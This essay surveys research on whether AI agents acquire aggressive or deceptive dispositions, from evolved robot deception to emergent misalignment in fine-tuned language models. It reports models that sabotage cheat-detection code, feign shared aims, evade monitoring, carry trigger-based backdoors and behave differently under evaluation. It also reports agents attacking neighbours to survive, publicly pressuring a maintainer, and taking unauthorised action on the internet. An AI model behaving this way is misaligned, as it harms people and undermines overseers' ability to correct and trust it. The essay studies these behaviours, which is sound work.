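In 2007, Dario Floreano, Sara Mitri, Laurent Keller and a colleague published an experiment with colonies of simulated robots that searched for food. Each arena contained food and poison, which both glowed red, so a robot could tell them apart only from close up. A robot gained points near the food and lost them near the poison. It could also turn on a blue light that the others could see. Genes set the connections in each robot's neural network, and for hundreds of generations the researchers bred from the robots with the best scores.

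Some colonies were made up of closely related robots and others of unrelated ones, and the researchers bred from either the best individuals or the best colonies. Useful signals evolved readily when the robots were related or when the researchers bred from the best colonies. But when the robots were unrelated and the researchers bred from the best individuals, misleading signals evolved and the colonies performed worse. A robot that lured others away from the food had less competition there.

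In a second experiment, published in 2009, Mitri, Floreano and Keller studied how robots come to hide information. The robots first evolved to find food while flashing blue lights at random. Because they gathered at the food, there was more light there, which other robots could use to find it. Selection then favoured robots whose lights revealed less about the food's location. The robots never hid the location completely, because hiding it brought less benefit as the light became a poorer guide.

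Markus Waibel, Floreano and Keller used similar methods in 2011 to find out when robots would share. The robots collected food in groups, and each could keep the points for an item or give them to the others. The researchers varied how closely the robots were related, how many points a robot gave up by sharing, and how many the others received. Hamilton's rule accurately predicted when sharing would evolve. For example, if the others received twice as many points as the sharer gave up, sharing could spread only when relatedness was above one half.

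Similar robots therefore became deceptive or generous depending on how closely related they were and how the researchers chose the parents. This supports Boudry and Friederich's claim that the people who control reproduction can shape the outcome. But the results also show that domestication can produce a trait nobody selected for, because the researchers bred the robots for finding food and got deception as well. They could avoid this by breeding from the best colonies. An AI company could similarly score whole teams of agents, though this might encourage agents to mislead other teams.

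### Larger networks in Gathering and Wolfpack

The agents in Gathering learned from points within one lifetime, and they attacked more when apples were scarce. Leibo and colleagues built a second game, Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase their prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance gets points, and each gets more if both are there. The wolves caught the prey together more often when the researchers increased the bonus for doing so or the distance within which it applied. Some pairs met before hunting, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

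A larger neural network made agents more likely to attack in Gathering, where attacking is the harder skill, but more likely to hunt together in Wolfpack, where coordinating with a partner is harder than hunting alone. Leibo and colleagues attribute both effects to a larger network's ability to learn the harder strategy.

So more capable agents are not necessarily more aggressive in general. They may be better at both fighting and cooperating, and the rewards would then determine which they learn. However, agents that gave more weight to future points cooperated less in both games.

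These results come from very small networks, with two layers of 32 units by default. Wolves in Wolfpack cannot attack each other, so a wolf that hunts alone is uncooperative rather than aggressive.

### Twelve agents in one orchard

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put 12 learning agents in a larger orchard that they could ruin. At each step, a missing apple had a 10% chance of growing back if more than four apples remained nearby, a 1% chance if only one or two remained, and no chance if none did. As in Gathering, agents could also fire a beam that earned no points but removed another agent, here for 25 steps.

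At first the agents moved and fired at random, but they soon learned not to use the beam, and apples stayed plentiful. By about the 900th round, they were so good at picking apples that they began to strip the orchard. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. The harvest recovered from about the 1,500th round, as agents learned to get more apples by removing rivals. They first did this when apples were very scarce, then also when they were less scarce, and conflict kept rising.

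The fighting helped the orchard recover, because fewer agents were picking apples at any one time. The harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often used up the apples before the round ended. In another version, only one of the 12 agents could fire. It learned to keep the others out of one part of the orchard, where it picked apples sustainably and collected more than they did.

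Late in training, an agent that used the beam did better than one that did not, whatever the others were doing. But the group did best when about seven of the 12 agents never fired it. A moderate amount of force therefore benefited the group, but each agent could gain by using more. Unlike people who share a fishery, these agents could not talk, make agreements or appeal to an authority, so the result does not show that force is the only way to protect a shared resource.

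Researchers still use games of this kind, and *SocialJax* (2025) provides a set of them for testing agents that learn from rewards. Language models face a similar problem in GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. Only the most capable models managed to share a resource without using it up, so restraint may be the harder skill here, as in Wolfpack. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* largely reproduces the GovSim results, including the effect of model size.

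### Two language models with no food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested eight language models as agents on a grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, gained 50 when it found food, and died when its energy ran out. It could also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The prompt included these rules but no goal.

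In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each, and there was no food. Masumori and Ikegami ran this test with their usual prompt and again with one extra sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The table shows the percentage of trials with attacks and with sharing.

| Model | Attacks, usual prompt | Attacks, "game" prompt | Sharing, usual prompt | Sharing, "game" prompt |
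|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masumori and Ikegami do not report the number of trials, but they almost certainly ran six for each model and prompt. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the standard deviations are consistent with six trials. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 shared an average of 0.333 times per trial with a standard deviation of 0.816, which matches two shares in one trial and none in the other five.

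GPT-4o therefore attacked in five of six trials with the usual prompt and in one of six with the other. If the extra sentence made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. The counts of zero are also uncertain, because a model that attacked in 30% of trials in the long run would have about a 12% chance of never attacking in six.

Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's lower attack rate in the "game" suggests that its usual aggression reflected a survival instinct rather than strategic play. But if the difference is real, one extra sentence in the prompt was enough to change the behaviour, which would not be expected of a lasting disposition. GPT-4o may also have been playing a role under both prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results are harder to interpret because the paper's table shows its attacks disappearing in the "game", while the text reports that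 they disappeared under the usual prompt.

The set-up also made attacking an obvious choice. Agents were told that they could "attack and kill" others for energy, and at every step they were asked whom they wanted to attack, if anyone. Milder wording in the prompt, such as "attack and eliminate", produced similar behaviour. An agent that stayed still could live for about 20 steps, or about 40 if it killed its neighbour at once. Sharing only moved energy from one agent to the other. Since no food ever appeared, an attack could only delay the attacker's death, though the agents had no way to know this.

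Some attackers gave reasons. One told its neighbour, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack," which is proactive aggression. Another agent wrote that its neighbour had already attacked it, so a few attacks may have been retaliation. But attacks were supposed to kill, so it is unclear how the agent could have survived one.

### Walking into poison

In a second test, Masumori and Ikegami told an agent to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. In one version, the path was safe. In the other, the agent had to cross a poison zone, and the prompt warned that it would die soon after entering. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model followed the instruction.

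| Model | Safe path | Poison zone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 83.3 |

The drop in compliance from 100% to 33% that Masumori and Ikegami report in their summary happened in only three of the eight models. Three others always followed the instruction, even when it led them into the poison.

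An agent might avoid the poison without caring about its own survival. The three models that always entered the zone moved an average of 6.7 squares north, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe path, so they may well have died before reaching the treasure. An agent that expected to die before reaching the treasure might reasonably have stopped because it had no way to complete its task, and its reasoning would resemble that of Russell's coffee-fetching robot.

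If these models had a general survival instinct, the ones that killed to stay alive should also have avoided the poison. Only GPT-4o clearly did both. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials but always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison but often gave its energy away. The two tests do not seem to measure a single tendency.

Masumori and Ikegami also conclude that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4o did attack more than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, so size alone cannot explain the aggression.

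### Towns of newer models

Newer models have since replaced all eight, and research can lag well behind model releases. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), for example, describes an arena in which agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, can attack each other. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) argue for studying language-model agents outside the closed worlds that researchers design, which is different from repeating the two-agent test.

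The closest comparison with newer models is *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Emergence AI. It put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. A different model controlled all the agents in each of four towns, and the fifth town had a mixture of the four models. The agents needed energy to stay alive and could work, talk, write and vote on new laws. They could also punch each other, steal and burn down buildings, although the towns' rules prohibited this.

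| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

Gizmodo reports the Gemini figure, and Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own account, gives the totals for Grok, GPT-5-mini and the mixed town. (Akkil and colleagues' paper counts 237 crimes in the mixed town, perhaps because it describes a different run.)

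Models that committed few crimes were not always good at living with others. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes, but they failed to do what they needed to survive, and all died within seven days. The Claude agents committed no crimes but were often dishonest. Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' claims against the town's accounts and found 18 cases in which Claude agents deceived others about resources. Typically, an agent that still had credits begged for more, saying it needed them to avoid shutting down. No other town had as many cases, though the Claude agents had far more time to lie than the Grok agents, who all died within four days. This deception was self-interested but not violent, so a count of attacks would miss it.

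The agents' behavior also seems to have depended on which other agents shared their town. Crimes made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed town. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed town. Agents that ran on the same model in the same town sometimes differed widely. Of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town, two committed 114 and 102 crimes, while the third committed three.

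Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and found the same broad pattern, but they report detailed results for only one run of each. They also used the companies' cheaper models rather than their best ones, and warn against treating the results as a ranking. A repeat of the study by researchers outside the company would be useful.

*The Energy Society* (2026) tests competition without violence. Its simulated agents use energy to generate text and stop working when they run out. Each day, the agents advise each other before choosing their own actions. When they were competing, some gave self-serving advice. As in the Claude town, agents that never attack may still mislead others when resources are limited.

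### Which results show a disposition

Tierra's parasites are the clearest case of a lasting disposition, because their descendants lacked the same instructions and could not reproduce alone in any environment. The robots also inherited the networks that made them deceptive or generous. PolyWorld's cannibals inherited their networks too, but they might have behaved quite differently in a world where newborns had no energy to take. The agents in Gathering learned their tendency to attack rather than inheriting it, and it also persisted when their surroundings changed.

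The simulations with language models cannot show that competition creates a disposition, because the models' weights don't change during them. They can reveal tendencies from earlier training. Differences in training are the most likely reason that four models behaved so differently in identical towns. But Grok's crime rate fell by about 90% when it was placed with different agents, so its behaviour also depended partly on the situation.

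Some experiments make this distinction harder to draw by telling the agents how to behave. In *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues told agents that genetic dissimilarity increases aggression, then studied whether they attacked strangers. Agents that did so might only have been following the description.

*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) comes closer to a fair test by comparing scarce, moderate and abundant resources. With language models, researchers should also vary the wording of prompts and run many more than six trials. If one model's true attack rate were 83% and another's were 50%, researchers would need nearly 30 trials of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

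### Whether the aggression recedes

None of these experiments shows an aggressive phase like a toddler's. The closest is the orchard with 12 agents, where firing fell early in training, but as in Gathering, the early shots were only random exploration, which the researchers gradually reduced. The agents fired more and more later in training, as they learned what the beam could do for them, which is nearly the reverse of a childhood phase.

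Tierra's parasites disappeared because other programs drove them extinct, not because individual parasites stopped being parasitic. A new kind of cheater later replaced them.

In the mixed town, the number of crimes rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned restraint. But according to Emergence AI, the total levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, and those deaths alone could explain the change even if the survivors behaved as before. Researchers would need to plot each surviving agent's crime rate over time to tell these explanations apart.

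Most of these worlds also gave agents little reason to become less aggressive. Parents object when a toddler hits, but nobody taught the agents in the orchard to stop firing, and they still benefited from it late in training. Perolat and colleagues' game would be a good way to test whether a change in conditions has a lasting effect. Once the agents fired often, researchers could make apples plentiful for a long period, then scarce again, and see how quickly the firing returned.

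## Do language models acquire such dispositions during training, and do they lose them?

The language models learned nothing lasting in the simulated towns, so the differences between them probably came from earlier training. Since 2025, researchers have studied that kind of training by teaching a model one bad habit and measuring what else changes. They found that training on a few thousand examples can make a model hostile on subjects that don't appear in the examples, and further training on far fewer examples can often undo most of the change.

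### Characters learned from text

A base model, which has only been through pretraining, continues whatever text it is given. To do this well, it has to represent the people in the text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story that a base model completed. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants the job himself, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to keep track of what David wants and of the fact that Linda doesn't know it.

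Marks and his co-authors work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In their account, a model learns many personas in pretraining, based on real people, fictional characters and science-fiction robots. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. So a model learns how to be hostile in pretraining, and later training mostly affects which character it plays by default. Unlike a trait that evolved by natural selection, hostility did not have to help any earlier model spread.

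In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for texts that could give rise to the hostile personas. They identified patterns of activity that cause misconduct in four open-weight models, then searched a million web documents for text linked to those patterns. They repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. This suggests that the personas come from such stories, but it doesn't show that a model would be harmless without them. Changing the pretraining text is a better test. Marks and colleagues report that Tice and colleagues did this in 2026, and found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI made the resulting assistant worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it better.

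Marks and colleagues also mention that early in post-training (the training that follows pretraining), AI assistants sometimes express a desire to take over the world and make as many paperclips as possible. This goal comes from a well-known thought experiment about dangerous AI, and developers have no obvious reason to reward it in training. The desire presumably becomes rarer as training continues, but they don't say how often it appears at each checkpoint.

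The paperclip character can also still appear in finished models, given the right context. When Anthropic's researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a few words about hiding a secret goal, the model completed the thought with "making paperclips".

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that an AI would not become resentful unless someone built resentment in, but Marks and colleagues suggest that a language model could pick it up from text. If the model represents the Assistant as a humanlike character whom people have mistreated, it might predict that this character would resent its developer, and then act accordingly. This is a prediction rather than a finding, but it would explain how a model could imitate an adolescent's resentment without having the instincts behind it.

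### Insecure code and hostile answers

The best-known experiment on how hostility spreads is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, roughly meaning malicious or harmful. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

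Two further experiments help explain this result. In the first, the model was trained on the same flawed code, but the users in the examples said they needed it for a computer security class. The model did not become broadly hostile. In the second, the model learned to write flawed code only when a request contained a particular trigger. It was then hostile when the trigger was present and almost never otherwise, so someone who tested it without the trigger would have thought it harmless.

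The model's hostility extended to many subjects, as we would expect of a disposition, but it could also depend entirely on one feature of the context. The hostility was also only verbal, and this experiment doesn't show whether a model that says humans should be enslaved would attack anyone if it had the means.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They asked it 44 questions and counted answers that showed an intention to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Asked for ten quick ways to make money, one model trained on wrong advice about cars first suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice did not have this effect. The researchers did not count a mere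 desire for more power as misaligned, so their score could miss some forms of self-interest.

Bad examples must do more than remove a model's safety training and reveal worse behavior it had already learned, because they also cause misalignment in a model that never had that training. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. At first, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas, for example by suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After training on bad advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version did after the same training.

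Forgetting may still play a part. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared how harmfully fine-tuned and pretrained models answered the same questions. Questions that drew more harmful answers from one kind of model tended to do so from the other, but the average correlation was only about 0.3, which accounts for roughly 9% of the variation. The researchers also fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. Even the most upvoted answers produced some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted produced more. Good chemistry answers do not suggest a villainous character, so fine-tuning may also cause damage by disrupting what the model learned earlier.

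### How one bad habit spreads

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, called features, some of which correspond to concepts people can recognise. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had become most active in the misaligned models. They then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see which caused misconduct.

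The most effective feature, which Wang and his co-authors called the "toxic persona" feature, responds strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), gives the example of German airmen in the Second World War laughing about shooting at a crowd. When the researchers strengthened the feature, the original GPT-4o answered like a comically evil character. When they weakened it in models they had made misaligned, the models behaved better. This almost completely suppressed misconduct in the model that had learned to write insecure code, but worked less well in the one that had learned to give bad legal advice.

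Vetter and colleagues got similar results with other models. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought misconduct close to its original level. These results are better evidence for the persona explanation than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the features directly and this changed the models' behaviour.

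Several of the ten features that Wang and colleagues found most effective concern sarcasm or satire rather than villainous personas, so a model that gives terrible advice may partly be imitating a humorous article. Models also become misaligned partly because certain other features become less active, as OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes. Reactivating some of these features made the models behave well again, but suppressing many of the most effective of these in the original model did little to corrupt it.

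In Marks and colleagues' explanation, one bad habit leads to others because training examples serve as evidence about the Assistant's character. An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a model starts with a 99% probability that the Assistant is a conscientious programmer and a 1% probability that it is a malicious one. A conscientious programmer writes insecure code in 5% of tasks, and a malicious one in 50%. Each insecure training example multiplies the odds that the Assistant is malicious by 10, so the probability rises from 1% to 9% after one example, 50% after two and 91% after three. In human writing, someone who sabotages code is also more likely to lie or make threats, so the model's behaviour changes on other subjects too.

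If the user had asked for insecure code, both kinds of programmer would have provided it, so the example would not have been evidence about the Assistant's character. This would explain why the model in the security class experiment did not become hostile. Developers can use this effect deliberately by adding an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

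Real training adjusts a model's internal numbers gradually and needs far more than three examples. The calculation also leaves out carelessness, the most common reason people write insecure code. Still, it shows how training could make a model more hostile without giving it any new drive, by changing which character the model gives the highest probability.

### Learning to cheat

Developers may accidentally reward a model for cheating, even though they do not normally train one on thousands of deliberately bad answers. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which tested whether rewarding cheating could have similar effects. They taught a pretrained model ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early with the signal that normally means success. They then trained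 the model with reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks in which such tricks worked.

At about the point when the model learned to cheat, its behaviour became worse on all the researchers' tests of misconduct, though nothing in training directly rewarded that misconduct. It reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with malicious people. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Such sabotage could protect its ability to cheat, so it resembles the self-interest that instrumental convergence predicts.

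MacDiarmid and his colleagues then gave the model ordinary safety training based on conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it carried out tasks as an agent. If they had tested it only in conversation, its misconduct would have appeared to rise and then fall, like a passing aggressive phase. More varied safety training worked better, as did inoculation prompting, in which a line in the instructions presented cheating as acceptable. Inoculation prompting reduced the model's eventual misalignment by 75–90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

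Cheating sometimes has narrower effects. Wang and colleagues also studied a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. It gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but it deceived people and undermined oversight more often than before. The toxic persona feature had also become more active, which suggests that the main test missed part of the change.

Researchers have since trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments in which they knew it could cheat. In simulations, it carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to avoid monitoring. But the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current task. It seems to have learned to do whatever earned reward on the task it was given, even when this harmed others. If cheating had simply taught it to act like a villain in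 general, we would expect it to misbehave more widely. Its behaviour is closer to that of the agents in Gathering, which attacked their rivals to get more apples.

### When the change happens

To test whether rewards alone could have this effect, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers. Misalignment increased as training continued, especially in a version of the model without safety training. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona or called itself "AntiGPT". These results suggest that rewards alone can bring out a hostile persona that a model had already learned, even if it isn't trained to imitate hostile or incorrect text.

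The last part of training is harder to interpret. Later checkpoints gave more incoherent answers, so Wang and his co-authors based their comparison on the latest checkpoint with less than 5% incoherence. This was sensible, since incoherent answers are weak evidence of a model's intentions. But their comparison could not show whether hostility began to decline after that checkpoint.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well models had learned the bad examples using the training loss, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting the training answers. In most cases, each halving of the loss added about the same amount of misalignment. They also varied how quickly one model learned at different points in training, but none of these schedules let it learn risky financial advice equally well while staying much better aligned on other subjects. The models did not generally become less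 misaligned as training on the bad examples continued.

The change can also be abrupt. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues describe a "phase transition", in which a model's internal learning and its behaviour both change direction suddenly. The term comes from physics, where it describes changes such as water freezing.

A model can change internally before it visibly misbehaves, so a researcher who looks only at its answers may date the start of the change too late. Wang and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of good and bad examples. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, though the models still gave no misaligned answers on the main test. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure.

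### How easily training reverses it

Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After about 120 examples, it gave almost no misaligned answers. (Their paper reports 0.1% after 35 training steps, because of one ambiguous answer, while OpenAI reports 0% after 30.) Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5% after 35 steps.

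But on a wider set of tests, several kinds of misconduct had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model trained on correct health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The health advice had mostly suppressed the hostility without removing the habit of writing insecure code that first caused it. Wang and his co-authors warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

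The calculation with the two programmers shows why reversal could be easy. A malicious programmer there writes secure code half the time and a conscientious one 95% of the time, so eleven secure answers would reduce the probability that the Assistant is malicious from 91% to slightly below 1%. But the model would still be able to play a malicious programmer, and three more insecure answers would raise the probability to about 90%.

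Toddlers usually become less aggressive as they mature and their parents correct them, but these models improved because researchers replaced the bad training with good training. According to Anthropic, xAI's chatbot Grok sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments for a brief period. The short duration doesn't show that the model matured either, because a company can change its chatbot's instructions or replace the model.

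### Amodei's worry about unstable personalities

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is about the dangers of very capable AI. The title refers to humanity's adolescence, because he thinks we are about to gain enormous power before we are mature enough to use it. He doesn't claim that AI systems go through an adolescence.

He does worry that models might develop personalities that we would call "psychotic, paranoid, violent, or unstable" in a human, and that a very powerful system with such a personality might even exterminate humanity. A model might also learn from science fiction to rebel, take a moral argument to an extreme, or decide that it is in a video game that it can win only by killing everyone else. He thinks even a desire for power could be part of a persona rather than the result of careful reasoning about how to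 achieve a goal.

Amodei rejects the view that training will inevitably make AI seek power. He thinks it wrongly assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal, when its motives are more varied and humanlike. He argues instead that models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons, that some will be coherent and persistent, and that some of those will be destructive. He considers this a real risk but does not think we can show from first principles that it is probable.

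The fine-tuning experiments support the first part of this argument, since few people would have predicted that training a model on bad advice about cars would lead it to recommend robbing a bank. They give less support to the idea that such dispositions persist, because a little training on good data removed most of the hostility in GPT-4o. But Amodei warns that a dangerous personality might not appear in testing or small-scale use. Betley and his co-authors created a model of this kind, which was hostile only when the prompt contained the trigger.

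### Whether the malice is only a story

Boudry thinks models mostly seem malicious because they are good at continuing stories. People wrote the text that models learned from, and people often deceive each other, so a model will produce deceptive text where deception fits the situation. He credits a similar point to Séb Krier, an AI researcher at Google. If you put a model in a story about a rogue AI, it will write what a rogue AI would say, just as it will declare its love in a romance.

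This is a good objection to tests with an obvious plot, where a model's behaviour may reflect the scene more than its usual tendencies. Claude Opus 4 talked about paperclips after researchers had written the start of a villain's thought for it. In the survival simulation, one sentence about playing a game may have changed how often GPT-4o attacked its neighbour.

The objection is weaker for models that researchers have fine-tuned on bad examples. These models can respond maliciously to a user who only says they are bored, and stories about rogue AIs don't usually begin that way. Boudry could answer that the training examples now serve as the earlier part of the story, and Marks and colleagues would largely agree. But if a model continues the same story in every conversation, it has a lasting tendency to behave like the villain, whether or not it has motives of its own.

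Background context and a changed character can also combine. Fine-tuning might make every character a model plays somewhat worse, or it might leave the characters unchanged but make the model play a bad one in more situations. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by varying both the role and the situation in their tests. For example, if a model misbehaves even when asked to play a kind nurse, the damage is probably not limited to one persona.

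Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant's character explains everything a model does. The underlying network may only simulate the character, or it may have goals of its own and play the Assistant only while this is useful. In the second case, a friendly character would be weak evidence of what the system would eventually do. Boudry argues that today's systems have no interests at all, so he would reject the second possibility, but the dispute about acted-out malice does not depend on whether the network has its own goals.

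Boudry concedes that even the appearance of deception can be worrying, because AI systems can copy the behaviour of deceptive people. Anthropic (2026) describes a similar case involving hostility. An agent known as MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a software library for drawing graphs. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The agent may have been continuing a familiar story about a wronged programmer and an unfair gatekeeper, but it publicly attacked a real person.

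The attack was reactive aggression because it followed a rejection, and also proactive aggression because it was a way to get the code accepted. A model that can only talk may describe a threat without carrying it out, but an agent that can publish, write code or spend money can do what its character would do. The victim suffers the same harm whether or not the agent is playing a role, but the distinction still matters because, if it is, changing the role might stop the behaviour.

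### A shelved model and ten repaired failures

In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to fix this, so its decision suggests that unwanted tendencies in the most capable models can be hard to train away in time for a planned release.

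Boudry could reasonably cite the same decision as evidence for his side, since OpenAI found a badly behaved model and chose not to spread it. It is also unclear how much the case involves aggression or self-interest, because an agent might exceed its authority out of eagerness to finish a task, without threatening anyone or trying to gain anything for itself. Outsiders can't tell whether the tendency was growing or receding when OpenAI shelved the model, because they don't have test results from earlier checkpoints.

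In a more encouraging study from August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers (AI systems that do research) mitigated ten alignment failures. This suggests that many kinds of misconduct can be reduced, and that AI could speed up the search for ways to do so. But mitigating a failure may make it rarer without removing its cause. Researchers also need to test a repaired model in settings the repair did not cover, because a model can behave well in conversation and badly as an agent, as the Anthropic model did.

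### What a test across checkpoints would need

To find out whether models go through an aggressive phase, researchers would have to test the same model repeatedly from early pretraining to release. A base model does not normally answer questions, but it can act as a rudimentary assistant if the question is part of a written dialogue. Researchers could use the same dialogues at every checkpoint so that changes in format would not affect the results.

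The tests should include ordinary conversations as well as tasks in which the model acts as an agent and could gain something by harming or deceiving others. Researchers should record attempts as well as successes, because an early checkpoint may try to attack a computer and fail only because it lacks the skill. They should also count incoherent answers separately, because a model that has stopped making sense might otherwise appear to have become peaceful.

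Each test needs many repetitions, because a rare failure may not appear even in 1,000 answers. Researchers should also train several copies of a model from different random starting points and plot each one separately, because an average can hide differences between models, just as it can between children.

A model may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. Marks and colleagues report that Hua and colleagues trained a model on documents stating that it wrote Python code in a certain style only during evaluations. The model then began to use that style when it knew or could infer that it was being evaluated. Researchers should therefore track features such as the toxic persona alongside the model's behaviour, and include tests that look like ordinary use. If hostility seems to disappear, they should repeat the conditions that first produced it and measure how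 quickly it returns.

Researchers have carried out parts of this test. Wang and colleagues measured misalignment as it grew during reinforcement learning and shrank during retraining, Zhang and colleagues related it to how much a model had learned, and MacDiarmid and colleagues tracked it as a model learned to cheat. But these experiments covered short periods of later training, mostly with data or tasks that the researchers chose because they expected them to cause problems. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic tested 14 models from six developers for misconduct, but those models had already finished training. No developer is known to have published results from the full test for a commercial model.

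## The risks such dispositions would pose and how they could be limited

Without published tests across training checkpoints, people outside the AI companies cannot tell when during training a model is most likely to do harm. This matters because developers and evaluators often give agents real tools during testing, so an agent could hurt people during a phase that more training would have ended. A lasting disposition could also go undetected in testing and do harm after release, and agents that copied themselves could evolve dispositions that nobody chose.

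### A short phase with real tools

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems during a test of AI agents' hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given them access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters to find out what they could do. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agents were trying to complete a cybersecurity challenge, and that most of the behaviour came from an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5.

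The incident shows that testing AI agents can endanger people who have nothing to do with the tests. It isn't evidence that such behavior is a temporary phase in training, because nobody knows whether further training would have made these agents behave better.

Unlike a toddler, a checkpoint can act in many places at once. If developers ran 10,000 copies for two days, the copies would act for about 55 years in total, so a phase that looks brief on a training curve could still include many chances to do harm. If the copies stole data during that phase, retraining the model afterwards would not recover it.

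Developers could reduce this risk by testing each checkpoint in a closed environment before giving it real tools, and by repeating the tests whenever training resumes. However, some behaviour may appear only when agents have real tools. For example, AISI would have learned less about what agents do on the open internet if it had not given them access to it.

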